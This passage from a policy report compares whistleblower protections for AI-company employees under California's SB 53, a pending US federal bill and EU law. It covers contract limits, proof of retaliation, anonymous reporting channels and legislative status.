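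The EU directive has a similar gap for dangers that break no law. It does cover reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, and an employee may go public if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to look for a danger can itself be a breach.

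All three would partly override private agreements. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Under the proposed federal act, nobody could sign away the right to report, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration first. The EU directive bars employers from using contracts to remove its protections. A confidentiality agreement could still stop an employee from telling a newspaper or posting the weights online, which is reasonable.

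Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could prove which account is true. SB 53 makes retaliation easier for a covered employee to prove. If the employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But concerns about child safety would not usually meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

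SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. Compartments can make the anonymity worthless, because a manager can probably guess who wrote a complaint if only ten people know about the project, rather than 2,000.

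It is too early to tell how well SB 53 works. Its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the state's first annual report on their use is not due until 2027. Congress could also replace some of the state's rules. Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would move frontier safety law from the states to the federal government, but it isn't clear whether that would include the whistleblower provisions.

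The federal whistleblower bill has been pending much longer. The U.S. Senate sent it to committee in May 2025, and Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026. It had still not passed on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A House discussion draft from June 2026 also included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

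Even if the federal bill passed unchanged, it would do little to help five teams that have each noticed one warning sign. Both it and SB 53 protect an employee who takes her concern to a superior, an official or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not one who asks an ordinary engineer on another team whether he has seen anything odd. She may need to ask him before she has a reasonable belief to report, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid it.
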